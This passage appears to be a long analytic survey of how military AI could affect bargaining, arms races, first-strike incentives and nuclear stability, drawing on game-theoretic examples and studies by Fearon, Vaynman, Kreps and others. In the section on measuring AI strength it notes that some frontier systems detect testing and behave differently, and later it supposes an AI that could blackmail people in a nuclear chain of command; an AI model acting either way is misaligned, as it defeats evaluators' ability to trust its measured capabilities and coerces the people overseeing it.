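Suppose state A makes state B a take-it-or-leave-it offer of a share of something worth 1, and war would cost each side 0.1. B's chance of winning a war is 40 percent if it is weak and 70 percent if it has become strong, perhaps because its AI finds targets much faster than A realises. Only B knows which is true. A weak B can expect 0.3 from fighting, so it will accept an offer of 0.3. A strong B can expect 0.6 and will accept nothing less.

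- If A offers 0.6, B accepts whether it is weak or strong, and A keeps 0.4.
- If A offers 0.3, a weak B accepts and A keeps 0.7. A strong B fights, and A can then expect only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.

If A puts the chance that B is weak at *q*, the low offer is worth 0.7*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) to A. This is more than the 0.4 A would get from the high offer when *q* is above 40 percent. So if A thinks B is equally likely to be weak or strong, it will make the low offer and run a 50 percent risk of war. Both states are acting rationally. If A knew how strong B was, it would offer 0.3 to a weak B and 0.6 to a strong one, and there would be no war.

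In general, let *d* be the difference between a strong and a weak B's chance of winning, and let *a* and *b* be the two sides' costs of war. A takes the gamble if

*q* > (*a* + *b*) / (*d* + *a* + *b*)

AI could change both *d* and the costs. If hidden AI raised a strong B's chance of winning to 90 percent instead of 70, A would gamble at any *q* above about 29 percent. If machines replaced soldiers and cut each side's cost to 0.02, the original threshold of 40 percent would fall to about 12 percent. If war cost each side 0.3, the threshold would rise to 67 percent. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reviews earlier models with similar results. In those models, war is more likely when a rival's possible strength varies more, and peace is certain only if the combined costs of war are large enough. In the example, if war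 cost B more than 0.7, as nuclear war may, even a strong B would rather take nothing than fight.

### Why AI strength is hard to measure and prove

Satellites can photograph ships, aircraft and missile silos, and analysts know roughly what each can do. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI cannot be counted this way, and that assessments of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. Developers compare models using benchmarks, standard tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, but a high score is weak evidence that a navy could use the model to find submarines. Some frontier systems can also tell when someone is testing them and behave differently, which makes the scores even less reliable.

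The military value of a model also depends on the organisation that uses it. In a chapter of the Perry World House and RAND collection, Fearon imagines an AI with brilliant ideas for a drone swarm. Somebody would still have to build the factories, and the armed forces would have to make thousands of small decisions before the swarm was useful in a war. Foreign intelligence services may well find it harder to judge a rival's ability to do this than to judge its models.

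Computing power is probably the best substitute for a count of weapons when a state estimates the strength of a rival's AI. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who wrote the chapter "Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster", thinks governments and companies can already estimate roughly how much computing power their rivals have. But a country may operate a data centre in another country, and outsiders can't easily tell what the chips are doing. A developer with better algorithms can also get much more out of the same chips.

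Counting military systems separately from civilian ones may not work either. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, political scientists who study arms control, give the example of a drone network for monitoring crops, which an army could use for reconnaissance or attack after small adjustments. They think AI could cut the time for such conversions from months to hours.

Even a state that wanted its rival to know the truth might not be able to prove it. A demonstration can show that a state has a capability but not that it has nothing better. Developers can copy code and hide the copies, so a state cannot easily prove that it has held back.

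Revealing a capability can also destroy its value. Rendall and colleagues worry that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its computer systems. Suppose state A has hidden malicious code in state B's command network and puts its own chance of winning a war at 80 percent. B doesn't know about the code and puts its own chance at 60 percent. If war would cost each side 0.1 of the stake, A wants more than 0.7 of it and B wants more than 0.5, so no division satisfies both. A could correct B's estimate by revealing the code, but B would then remove it.

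Fearon thinks this kind of uncertainty could be "a mild force for peace" if both sides had it. A government that suspects a rival has penetrated its systems will have less confidence in any complex military operation, including an attack of its own. For this to happen, both governments must know that they may be vulnerable, and the government in the malware example does not know this.

### Bluffing and concealment

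In the first example, a weak B that convinced A it was strong would get 0.6 instead of 0.3, so it has an incentive to claim strength. A knows this and will discount B's claims, even if they are true.

Bluffs sometimes work. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that in 1961 the United States, which had 40 of these missiles, learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. The United States kept building anyway and had more than 1,000 by 1965, so the bluff seems to have hurt Moscow more than it helped.

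A strong B could avoid war by proving its strength, but it would gain nothing by doing so. A makes the only offer and would offer just 0.6, which is what B can expect from fighting. With more bargaining power, a strong B could gain from being believed. If the proof also helped A prepare countermeasures that cut B's chance of winning from 70 to 50 percent, A would need to offer only 0.4. B would then do better to keep its strength secret and accept some risk of war. Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori reached a similar conclusion in a formal model. As Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise it, states prefer to keep their capabilities private because secrecy gets them better bargains, even when it makes war more likely.

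Concealment can also prevent a race or an attack. South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990, and kept the programme secret because both superpowers opposed it. Other countries were suspicious but did not know how far the programme had got, and they responded moderately. A state close to AGI might have a similar motive for secrecy. In another model that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite, Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe found that a rival's estimate of how long a weapons programme needs to finish predicts preventive war better than the programme's existence does. If so, a state has most reason to hide its progress when it is nearly finished.

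The rule that weak states bluff and strong ones conceal is only approximate. Andrew Kydd, for instance, has argued that states with a reputation for weakness tend to arm in private. The AI race is also unusual because much of what is said about it comes from companies, which have their own reasons to exaggerate. Karl Mueller of RAND notes that they benefit from high expectations of AGI, which attract investment, and that the US government has a comparatively small voice. A sales pitch to American investors could therefore work as a bluff that nobody in Washington intended, leading a Chinese official who believed it to fear an American lead that does not exist.

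### A model of racing under uncertainty

Emery-Xu and colleagues also built their own model, in which two states race to develop a powerful but dangerous military technology, such as advanced AI. Each state has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is its capability minus its safety level. The winner deploys the technology. If it chose a safety level of 0.7, the technology has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster that harms both states equally.

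A state gets 1 if it wins and the technology works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If its rival wins and the technology works, it gets 1 − *η*, where *η* stands for the enmity between them. When *η* is 1, a state dislikes its rival's success as much as a disaster. Luck also plays a part in who wins. A state's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−*m* × lead))

where the lead is its performance minus its rival's, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state has a 55 percent chance of winning if *m* is 1 and a 98 percent chance if *m* is 20.

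Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three assumptions about what the states know:

- With no information, neither state knows even its own capability. Neither can tell whether cutting corners would help, so both are relatively cautious.
- With private information, each state knows only its own capability. More capable states choose more safety because they expect to win anyway, and the main danger is that a weak state cuts corners and wins.
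- With public information, each state knows both capabilities, and its choice depends on the gap between them.

The effect of public information is clearest when the race is so decisive that the better performer always wins. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to the gap in capability divided by *η*, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose *η* is 0.9. If the gap is 0.45, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. If the gap is only 0.09, safety falls to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90 percent. If the gap is 0.9 or more, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

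Revealing capabilities therefore has opposite effects, depending on how close the states are. If they discover they are far apart, they compete less, because the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader has little to fear, but if they discover they are close, they cut safety drastically in order to win. In one simulation, with *η* at 0.9, public information was safer than private information when *m* was below about 6, the value at which a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning, and more dangerous when *m* was higher. Having no information was always at least as safe as having private information, and more enmity never made the states choose more safety.

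Emery-Xu and colleagues use Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957, to illustrate the danger of discovering a small gap between rivals. President Eisenhower had put little emphasis on speed in the American satellite programme, partly because the US government underestimated Soviet progress. After the launch he made the programme a priority, and the first American satellite was in orbit within four months.

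The bad outcome in this model is a technological disaster, not a war. The states can't attack each other or make a deal. They also can't choose to disclose their capabilities, bluff or spy, so the model doesn't show whether a state would choose to be open. The finding that openness is dangerous when rivals are closely matched does not directly apply to war. In the bargaining example, if A knows how strong B is, it can make an offer that B will accept, whether or not the two are closely matched.

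The importance of decisiveness probably carries over to war. If leaders believe that a small lead will settle everything, news that a rival is just behind gives them a reason to speed up, and perhaps to attack before the rival catches up. The calming effect of a large gap is less likely to carry over, because a laggard that gives up in this model has no other option. A real laggard could attack, as Katzke and Futerman warn. Disclosure could therefore make a disaster less likely but a preventive attack more likely.

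### Whether AI could reduce miscalculation

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in "Racing Toward Clarity" (2025) that developing AGI faster could make the world safer. In her view, the greatest danger is the long period before AGI arrives, when states are unsure of each other's capabilities, intentions and red lines. She argues that a faster and more open path to AGI would shorten this period, which she compares with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the superpowers contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

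Kreps also expects AGI itself to help governments understand each other. She thinks of it more as a tool for prediction than as a weapon. It could estimate the economic damage from sanctions, the domestic effects of a blockade or the chance that a proxy war would escalate. If rival governments ran simulations with shared formats and assumptions, their expectations might converge even if their aims still differed. In the first example, this would be like giving A a better estimate of B's strength. Rendall and colleagues add that AGI might be less prone than people to emotion and other sources of misjudgement, though they also expect it to make deception easier.

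Reconnaissance satellites, an earlier technology, provide some evidence. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War*, an essay from a summer research project at Stanford, cites a finding by Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke that states with these satellites are significantly less likely to take part in militarized disputes with high casualties. A militarized dispute is a recorded case in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Satellites reduce private information and make surprise attacks harder. But states with satellites also tend to be rich and powerful, so this is fairly weak evidence about what better AI would do.

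The essay suggests that AI prediction would make war less likely between a great power and a small one but would not change much between two great powers, because great powers can respond to better prediction by creating new uncertainty. When satellites made the physical world easier to observe, for example, states could turn to hacking and other forms of secrecy. Each government might also trust its own national system and dismiss the other's forecasts as propaganda.

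Fearon doubts that the forecasts would be good enough. If a general privately flips a coin to choose a line of attack, no AI can predict the choice before the order goes out. Whether the United States and China will fight in a given year depends on a vast number of interactions that nobody can observe. Better models might help with such questions, but there would be no test data to show whether their forecasts had improved or were badly misleading. This is a strong objection to relying on AI to predict wars, though it matters less for narrower tasks such as estimating how many drones a factory can produce.

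Additional but imperfect information can also make war more likely. Suppose A thinks there is only a 30 percent chance that B is weak, so it makes the high offer and there is no war. Now suppose A acquires an AI system that identifies B's strength correctly 90 percent of the time. If the system classifies B as weak, A raises its estimate to about 79 percent and makes the low offer. There is a 7 percent chance (0.7 × 0.1) that B is strong but the system classifies it as weak, so the risk of war rises from zero to 7 percent. If A had started with an estimate of 50 percent, however, the same system would have cut the risk from 50 percent to 5 percent. Better intelligence would therefore help most where governments are already making offers that risk war, and it could raise the risk where uncertainty is keeping them cautious.

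Kreps's argument about speed assumes enough openness for governments to observe things like benchmark results and the scale of training. She accepts that an open state could lose out to a secretive one, and that China might prefer secrecy. Brundage fears that intense competition will instead lead states to assume the worst about each other's progress. Kreps expects AGI to take 15 to 30 years, while Brundage expected in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people. If he is roughly right, there is no long ambiguous period for acceleration to shorten.

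The Cold War comparison also doesn't clearly support Kreps. The Korean War, the second major Berlin crisis and the Cuban missile crisis all came after both superpowers had tested nuclear weapons, so acquiring the weapons did not end the uncertainty about how each side would use them. Her case for shared information is stronger than her case for speed, since governments could exchange information without racing.

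### Why states resist inspection

Inspections could reduce private information, but arms control agreements are historically rare, even though arming is expensive and both sides could save money by limiting it. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this as a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it puts the state in danger. The information that inspectors need can also reveal other military capabilities or targets, according to a Belfer Center notice of a seminar by Vaynman. If no level of monitoring achieves both aims, states keep arming although both would prefer a deal.

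How bad the trade-off is depends on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how the mixture of civilian and military uses affects the prospects for arms control. Vaynman and Volpe later argued in a chapter for Perry World House and RAND that AI falls into a "dead zone" where agreements are nearly impossible to verify. Civilian and military AI look almost identical from outside, so inspectors would need access to code and internal systems to tell them apart. Because AI is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, this access could expose trade secrets and military weaknesses unrelated to the agreement.

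Vaynman and Volpe reject proposals for an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. An IAEA visit to a nuclear power plant reveals little about a country's conventional forces, but inspectors of a frontier AI model might need to see its algorithms, its training data and the military's plans for using it.

Inspecting a state's AI programme may also make a preventive attack on it easier. A list of data centres and what each one does could reassure a rival, but a rival that wanted to stop the programme could use the list to choose targets. Mueller makes the general point that openness may reduce suspicion while increasing a rival's ability to attack, and this applies to the openness that MAIM requires.

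Brundage is more hopeful about verification. He would start with computing power, because few companies make advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide. Inspectors could account for how a country used all but a small amount of its computing power. Special hardware might confirm that an AI system had certain properties without revealing anything else about it. Brundage concedes that external signs alone probably can't show whether a data centre is doing civilian or military work, and that the technical methods need much more research. If those methods worked, they would largely solve the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, because a state could prove compliance without exposing the rest of its programme.

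Vaynman and Volpe instead propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example with digital watermarks or separate hardware. They point out that long-range missiles and space rockets were once deployed in much the same way, until the superpowers put missiles in hardened underground silos and kept space rockets above ground. Such differences might help inspectors monitor systems that members had agreed to mark, but they would help much less against a state that secretly ran military software on civilian chips, which would worry a rival most.

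Agreements are still possible. An analysis in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, finds that arms control has been possible whether relations were tense or good, provided that negotiators balanced openness against secrecy. Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange AI testing methods. Such an exchange would reveal little that an attacker could use, but the two countries could run the same tests without either learning how strong the other's models were.

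## Theory of first-strike incentives and the survival of nuclear forces

If attacking first gives a large enough advantage, two states can go to war even when both know exactly how strong each side is and expect no shift in power. Such an attack is pre-emptive rather than preventive, meaning that a state strikes because it believes its rival is about to.

### When striking first leaves no bargain

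Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* illustrates the problem of first-strike incentives with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. There is no sheriff, so neither can trust the other's promise to keep the peace. The threat of later punishment often deters cheating between people who deal with each other repeatedly, but it doesn't work here because the victim would be dead.

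For two states dividing something worth 1, let *f* be A's chance of winning if it attacks first and *s* its chance if B does. War costs them *a* and *b*. A can expect *f* − *a* from attacking, so it keeps the peace only if its share is larger than that. B can expect (1 − *s*) − *b* from attacking, so it keeps the peace only if A's share is smaller than *s* + *b*. A stable settlement has to give A something between *f* − *a* and *s* + *b*, and no such settlement exists if

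*f* − *s* > *a* + *b*

The left side is the first-strike advantage and the right side is the combined cost of war. Suppose war costs each side 0.15 and each has an even chance of winning, no matter who attacks first. Any share for A between 0.35 and 0.65 would then keep the peace.

- If A wins 60 percent of the time when it strikes first and 40 percent when it strikes second, only shares between 0.45 and 0.55 remain.
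- If the figures are 70 and 30 percent, A needs more than 0.55 and B will leave it less than 0.45, so no settlement is stable.

The less states lose by fighting, the more dangerous any given first-strike advantage is. If war destroyed only 0.05 of the stake's value for each side, there would be no stable settlement even if a state had a 60 percent chance of winning by striking first and a 40 percent chance if it struck second.

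The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) points out that both sides would still prefer some deals to war. If a state has a 70 percent chance of winning when it strikes first and a 30 percent chance when its rival does, an even split gives each side 0.5, while a war in which both attacked at once would give each about 0.35. But a surprise attack would give the attacker 0.55, and neither side can commit to not launching one. In Powell's account, a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift of power towards the rival. The problem is therefore closely related to the one behind preventive war, but the shift happens in days or hours instead of years.

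Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often closes the bargaining range completely. If it did, one side would always want to attack, whatever settlement the two reached. In 1914, European leaders held extreme views about the benefits of striking first, yet they had been living at peace with the same weapons. During the crisis that July, they began to worry about the military advantage only late on, and striking first also had serious political drawbacks. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages usually narrow the range, which makes other problems, such as private information, more likely to lead to war.

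He also distinguishes two other meanings of offensive advantage. If AI only made attacking less costly than defending, the range would narrow but not close. If AI made total victory and total defeat more likely and stalemate less likely, states that care mostly about survival might find war less attractive, and the range could widen. So even if AI favours the offence, it doesn't necessarily make war more likely.

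### Reciprocal fear of surprise attack

A first-strike advantage can be dangerous even when it is small enough to leave settlements that both sides prefer to war, if each side is afraid of the other. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling examined whether a small initial chance of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect, as each side's fear increased the other's, even between rational players who understood their predicament.

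Suppose a state would lose 100 if its rival struck first and 60 if it struck first itself. It should attack if it puts the chance that its rival is about to strike above 60 percent. If it would lose only 10 by striking first, because the strike would destroy most of the rival's weapons, it should attack if it puts that chance above 10 percent.

Suppose each government sees a 5 percent chance that the other will attack whatever happens. It also sees a 10 percent chance that the other is nervous and will attack if it puts its own risk of being attacked at 5 percent or more, and a 20 percent chance that the other is calmer and will attack only if it puts that risk at 15 percent or more. The possibility of a nervous rival raises the risk from 5 to 15 percent. A calmer rival would then attack too, raising the risk to 35 percent, although neither government has become more hostile. If there were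 no chance that the rival was nervous, the risk would stay at 5 percent.

Fearon thinks two governments should usually be able to resolve this problem through talks if neither wants to attack a peaceful rival. This is a good argument for the direct US–Chinese channel that Bessent described in November 2026. The channel would help less in a crisis if each side suspected the other of using the talks to gain time.

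### Whether AI favours attackers

AI could increase the first-strike advantage in a conventional war by finding more targets, faster and more accurately. Fearon's 2025 chapter for Perry World House and RAND, "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", gives the example of a Chinese attempt to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. US bases and ships in the western Pacific are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles. Fearon proposes spreading conventional missiles among submarines, mobile launchers and bombers to make them about as hard to find as nuclear ones. An American commander whose missiles were likely to survive the first hours would have less reason to fire them early.

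Armed forces that rely on AI may also be fragile. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops with more than 300 people, notes that military AI needs reliable power and fast data connections, and that an enemy may target both. A drone fleet that is powerful but nearly useless without its network is a tempting target, and its owner has a reason to use it before the network goes down.

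Hidden malicious code has a similar effect, because the attacker may have to use it before the defender finds it. Fearon thinks a state could gain a great deal in the short run if its AI found every flaw in its own networks while disabling its rival's command and surveillance systems, though he doesn't know whether this is realistic. The same AI can find flaws for attackers or defenders, and the balance probably depends on who finds them first and how quickly defenders can repair them. The Federation of American Scientists wants governments to restrict the AI capabilities that most help attackers while defenders catch up.

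On land, Fearon guesses that AI will favour the defence once both sides have it, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better surveillance and more accurate fire will make them easier to spot and hit. Drones have helped Ukraine hold off Russian advances, but they also helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, which suggests that the first army to exploit a technology can attack successfully before others adapt. Fearon's argument also seems to apply to Taiwan, since an invasion fleet would have to cross more than 100 kilometres of water in full view. But it applies only if the defenders' missiles survive the opening attack, and it has little bearing on cyberspace, where an attacker has no ground to cross.

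Leaders may misjudge whether AI rewards striking first. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) compares the widespread belief that it does with the belief before the First World War that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured attack. That belief helped rush Europe into war, although the technologies turned out to favour the defence.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

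Between nuclear powers, the damage from retaliation would outweigh any ordinary advantage of striking first. An attacker would gain from a first strike only if it could destroy or block nearly all of its rival's second-strike force.

Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to let a state launch a nuclear first strike without suffering devastating retaliation. The state would need to disarm its rival in a single strike or build a nearly perfect defence against whatever weapons survived.

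Submarines and mobile missile launchers survive because they are hard to find: the ocean is large and noisy, and the launchers keep moving. AI could make both easier to find by combining data from satellites, radar, underwater microphones and intercepted messages, which is known as sensor fusion. Rendall and colleagues cite several writers who fear that this could expose a country's submarines and launchers.

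A country that felt threatened could respond in many ways, such as using decoys, keeping bombers in the air or hiding spare weapons underground. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, a suggestion that Fearon credits to Andrew Lim. The attacker would have to destroy every submarine and launcher at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could realistically rehearse, so Fearon doesn't see how even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success.

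Suppose a country has 50 hidden launchers with one missile each, and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying any one of them. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has an 8 percent chance of destroying them all. At 99 percent per launcher, that chance rises to 61 percent, which leaves a 39 percent chance that at least one missile survives. But the outcomes might not be independent. A single flaw in the attacker's software could spare half the launchers, and the attacker might not discover it until the attack was under way.

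Edward Geist provides the best technical support for Fearon's case, and Fearon draws heavily on Geist's 2023 book on AI and nuclear warfare. Geist argues that the sensor fusion needed for a disarming strike may be beyond any computer, including a quantum computer, and that decoys can make it harder still. In a 2025 RAND working paper, Geist and Alvin Moon examined more generally how physics and computational complexity limit superintelligence. These limits are a serious obstacle to an attacker who wants to be certain that a disarming strike would work. But such results often concern exact solutions to the hardest cases, and an attacker might settle for a good approximation.

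The 2026 war with Iran provides a rough comparison. AI Frontiers reports that US forces used AI to help hit more than 10,000 targets in four weeks. Iran's forces kept trying to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones found them. Iran had much weaker defences than a major nuclear power, but its missiles were conventional. A few surviving missiles would matter far more if they carried nuclear warheads.

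### Missile defence and command systems

AI might improve missile defence by distinguishing warheads from decoys and assigning interceptors faster than people can. Fearon thinks perfect missile defence is even harder to achieve than a disarming first strike. An opponent could build more missiles and decoys, or use weapons that change course unpredictably. It could also avoid the defences, for example by smuggling small nuclear weapons into the defender's territory or placing them on underwater drones near the defender's ports. Fearon notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. American missile defence seems to be one reason Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range.

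The more plausible worry is that imperfect missile defence could make an imperfect first strike look good enough. In the example with 50 launchers, an attacker with a 95 percent chance of destroying each one had only an 8 percent chance of escaping retaliation. If its defences could also stop 80 percent of the surviving missiles, its chance of escaping retaliation would rise to 61 percent. Few leaders would accept a 39 percent risk of losing at least one city for any ordinary gain, but a leader who already expected a nuclear attack might see striking first as the better option.

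The other way to block retaliation is to attack the systems that carry the order to launch. A cyberattack might disable them, but probably only temporarily, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Fearon recommends separating nuclear systems much more strictly from other networks and protecting the necessary radio links with encryption and printed code tables. Separation can still fail, as it did when Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, reached a plant with no internet connection. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in the chain of command, although he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five biggest problems if such an AI existed.

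He makes a strong case that no leader could be confident of a disarming strike against a well-prepared rival. He is less reassuring about the period when AI is making such a strike more likely to succeed. He accepts that AI could weaken existing forces and that efforts to restore them could create new dangers. Smuggled or underwater weapons, for example, would look very much like preparations for a surprise attack. A state might also need years to build new submarines, while its rival could improve its software much faster. This delay would probably matter more to China, which has about 600 warheads, than to the United States, which has about 3,700 according to AI Frontiers.

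### False alarms and automated decisions

Fearon thinks a premeditated first strike would be unlikely even if its chances of success improved. He sees more danger in reciprocal fear during an intense crisis. In such a crisis, leaders' beliefs matter more than AI's actual capabilities. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it thinks a rival is close to neutralising its deterrent.

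A state that doubts its weapons would survive can plan to launch on warning, firing as soon as its sensors report incoming missiles. This protects its ability to retaliate but makes it dependent on the sensors. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported an American attack that wasn't happening, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false.

An early-warning alarm is more convincing in a crisis. Suppose a system detects 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 100,000, the chance that an alarm is real is only about 1 percent. If leaders in a crisis put the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 100, the same alarm raises their estimate to about 91 percent. When each side fears that the other will strike first, a harmless malfunction can therefore become a reason to launch,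 even if the equipment is as reliable as before.

AI could also leave leaders less time to check whether an alarm is real. A traditional missile attack gives them roughly 15 to 30 minutes, according to AI Frontiers. Hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could reduce this to less than ten. People under such pressure tend to fix on the first idea suggested. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials proposed many of the most dangerous options in the early days and had time to reject them. The Federation of American Scientists adds that officials in a hurry may defer to a confident AI system whose reasoning they cannot examine. A government that trusts its submarines to survive can wait to find out whether an alarm is real, but it loses that time if it believes, even mistakenly, that they are vulnerable.

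A government in this position might also consider automating part of the decision. Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and point to the Soviet "dead hand", a system for ensuring retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. In principle, such a system can make a crisis safer, because leaders who know that their death won't prevent retaliation have less reason to launch early. But it can also malfunction, and an adversary might manipulate an AI system that controlled it.

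AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to let AI decide on a nuclear launch, however language models behave in simulated crises. Leaders rarely want to give up their most important decision, and there are no data from real nuclear wars to train a system on. The US defence authorisation act for 2025 calls for a human in the loop, and Presidents Xi and Biden agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions.

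This is fairly good evidence about formal launch authority in the United States and China. It is weaker evidence about other nuclear states, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that all of them would respect such a limit. Keeping a human in the loop also offers little protection if AI has produced the warning, ranked the options and left the human five minutes to choose.

### Limited wars between nuclear powers

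Secure nuclear forces make all-out war less likely but may make smaller wars more likely. This is the stability–instability paradox, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder set out in the 1960s. If neither side can disarm the other, each expects the other to avoid nuclear war and may feel freer to start a limited conflict.

Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A serious conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid. North Korea has a tiny economy, but it can deter an American invasion because its rulers care more about staying in power than the United States cares about removing them. In a conflict over Taiwan, an American lead in military AI might therefore matter less than how much each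 government was willing to risk.

*Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare* (James Johnson, 2024) contrasts two interpretations of the paradox. On the usual "red-line" view, fear of nuclear war reliably limits escalation, so small wars are fairly safe to fight. On the "brinkmanship" view, states start or escalate small conflicts to pressure the other side with the danger of losing control, and they sometimes do lose control. Johnson favours the second view and thinks AI strengthens it, because AI makes warfare faster and more complex, which leaves people with less control.

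The disagreement matters because a leader's decision to attack depends mostly on the risk of escalation. Suppose a state values the gain from a limited attack at 1, the conventional losses at 0.2, and the losses from a nuclear war at 100. The attack is worthwhile if the risk of nuclear war is below about 0.8 percent. Drones that cut the conventional losses to 0.05 would raise this threshold only to just over 0.9 percent, so lower conventional losses alone make little difference. But if leaders trusted the red line and put the risk at 0.5 percent, they would attack. If automated forces had in fact raised the risk to 3 percent, the attack would have an expected loss of more than 2.

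AI-enabled forces could raise this risk. The Federation of American Scientists warns that a conventional strike on radars or command centres may look like an attempt to disable nuclear forces, because these systems often serve both conventional and nuclear forces. A cyberattack could provoke a missile strike. Once a strike has happened, leaders may find it politically hard to back down, even if they learn that an error caused it.

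The evidence for either interpretation is thin. No state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, and no nuclear powers have fought an AI-enabled war against each other. Johnson notes that most qualitative research concentrates on India and Pakistan or on the Cold War superpowers, which makes it easy to find cases that fit the theory. Causation could also run the other way, since states that already fight each other have more reason to acquire nuclear weapons. Johnson tests the assumptions of the red-line view with fictional accounts of a Taiwan crisis, which he says are not predictions.

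## Statistics on past arms races and war

Formal theory can show how an arms race might lead to war, but not how often one does. In an essay first published in 1958, the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1987) asked when arms races are a prelude to war and when they are a substitute for it. Since the late 1970s, researchers have tried to answer with statistics, mostly by checking whether militarized disputes led to war more often when the states involved had been in an arms race. On the whole they did, but it is much less clear that the arms races were the reason.

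### Counting disputes that became wars

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. He fitted a smooth curve to each power's military spending to estimate its growth rate, then multiplied the two rates for each dispute. The product should be high only if both powers were expanding their forces rapidly at the same time. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race by this measure, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71. Wallace concluded that arms races are at least an early warning of escalation and may well play a central part in it.

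Critics pointed out that Wallace never released his index values and that others could not reproduce them. Multiplying the two states' growth rates can also make one state's build-up look like a race. Growth of 25 percent in one state and 4 percent in the other gives the same product as growth of 10 percent in both, although Wallace considered 4 percent normal.

In *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look*, Diehl (1983) tried to repeat the study with a revised index and serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970. Only 25 percent of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and almost 77 percent of the wars came after periods without one. Controlling for the century and for one-sided build-ups made no difference.

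Most disputes of any kind came after periods without a build-up, so the 77 percent figure is less damaging than it sounds. One of Diehl's tables, whose counts differ slightly from the percentages above, has 3 wars among 13 disputes with a build-up (23 percent) and 9 among 73 without (12 percent). Periods without a build-up therefore account for 75 percent of the wars but 85 percent of the disputes. The difference between the two war rates could easily be chance, since one this large would appear about 30 percent of the time if build-ups had no effect. But with only 12 wars, the counts are also consistent with a sixfold increase in risk. Diehl's study is good evidence against Wallace's figures but weak evidence that arms races are harmless.

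Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the disagreement by testing the competing measures on the competing sets of disputes. The link between arming and war was positive and statistically significant whichever measure and set she used. When she applied Diehl's index to all militarized disputes between major powers, for example, 14 of the 53 with an arms race became wars, compared with 17 of the 204 without. If there were no link, a gap that large would arise by chance about three times in 10,000.

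| Study | Disputes with an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 19 |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) | 1.9 |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 3.2 |

In Sample's data, the risk of war after an arms race was roughly three times the usual risk, far below Wallace's figure. About three-quarters of the disputes between racing powers ended without war. Newer data on 2,324 confrontations between strategic rivals (pairs of states that see each other as threatening competitors) show similar rates, although the measure of build-ups is still provisional. War followed 20 of the 95 confrontations that began during a mutual build-up (21 percent) and 180 of the other 2,229 (8 percent).

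### Why the figures changed

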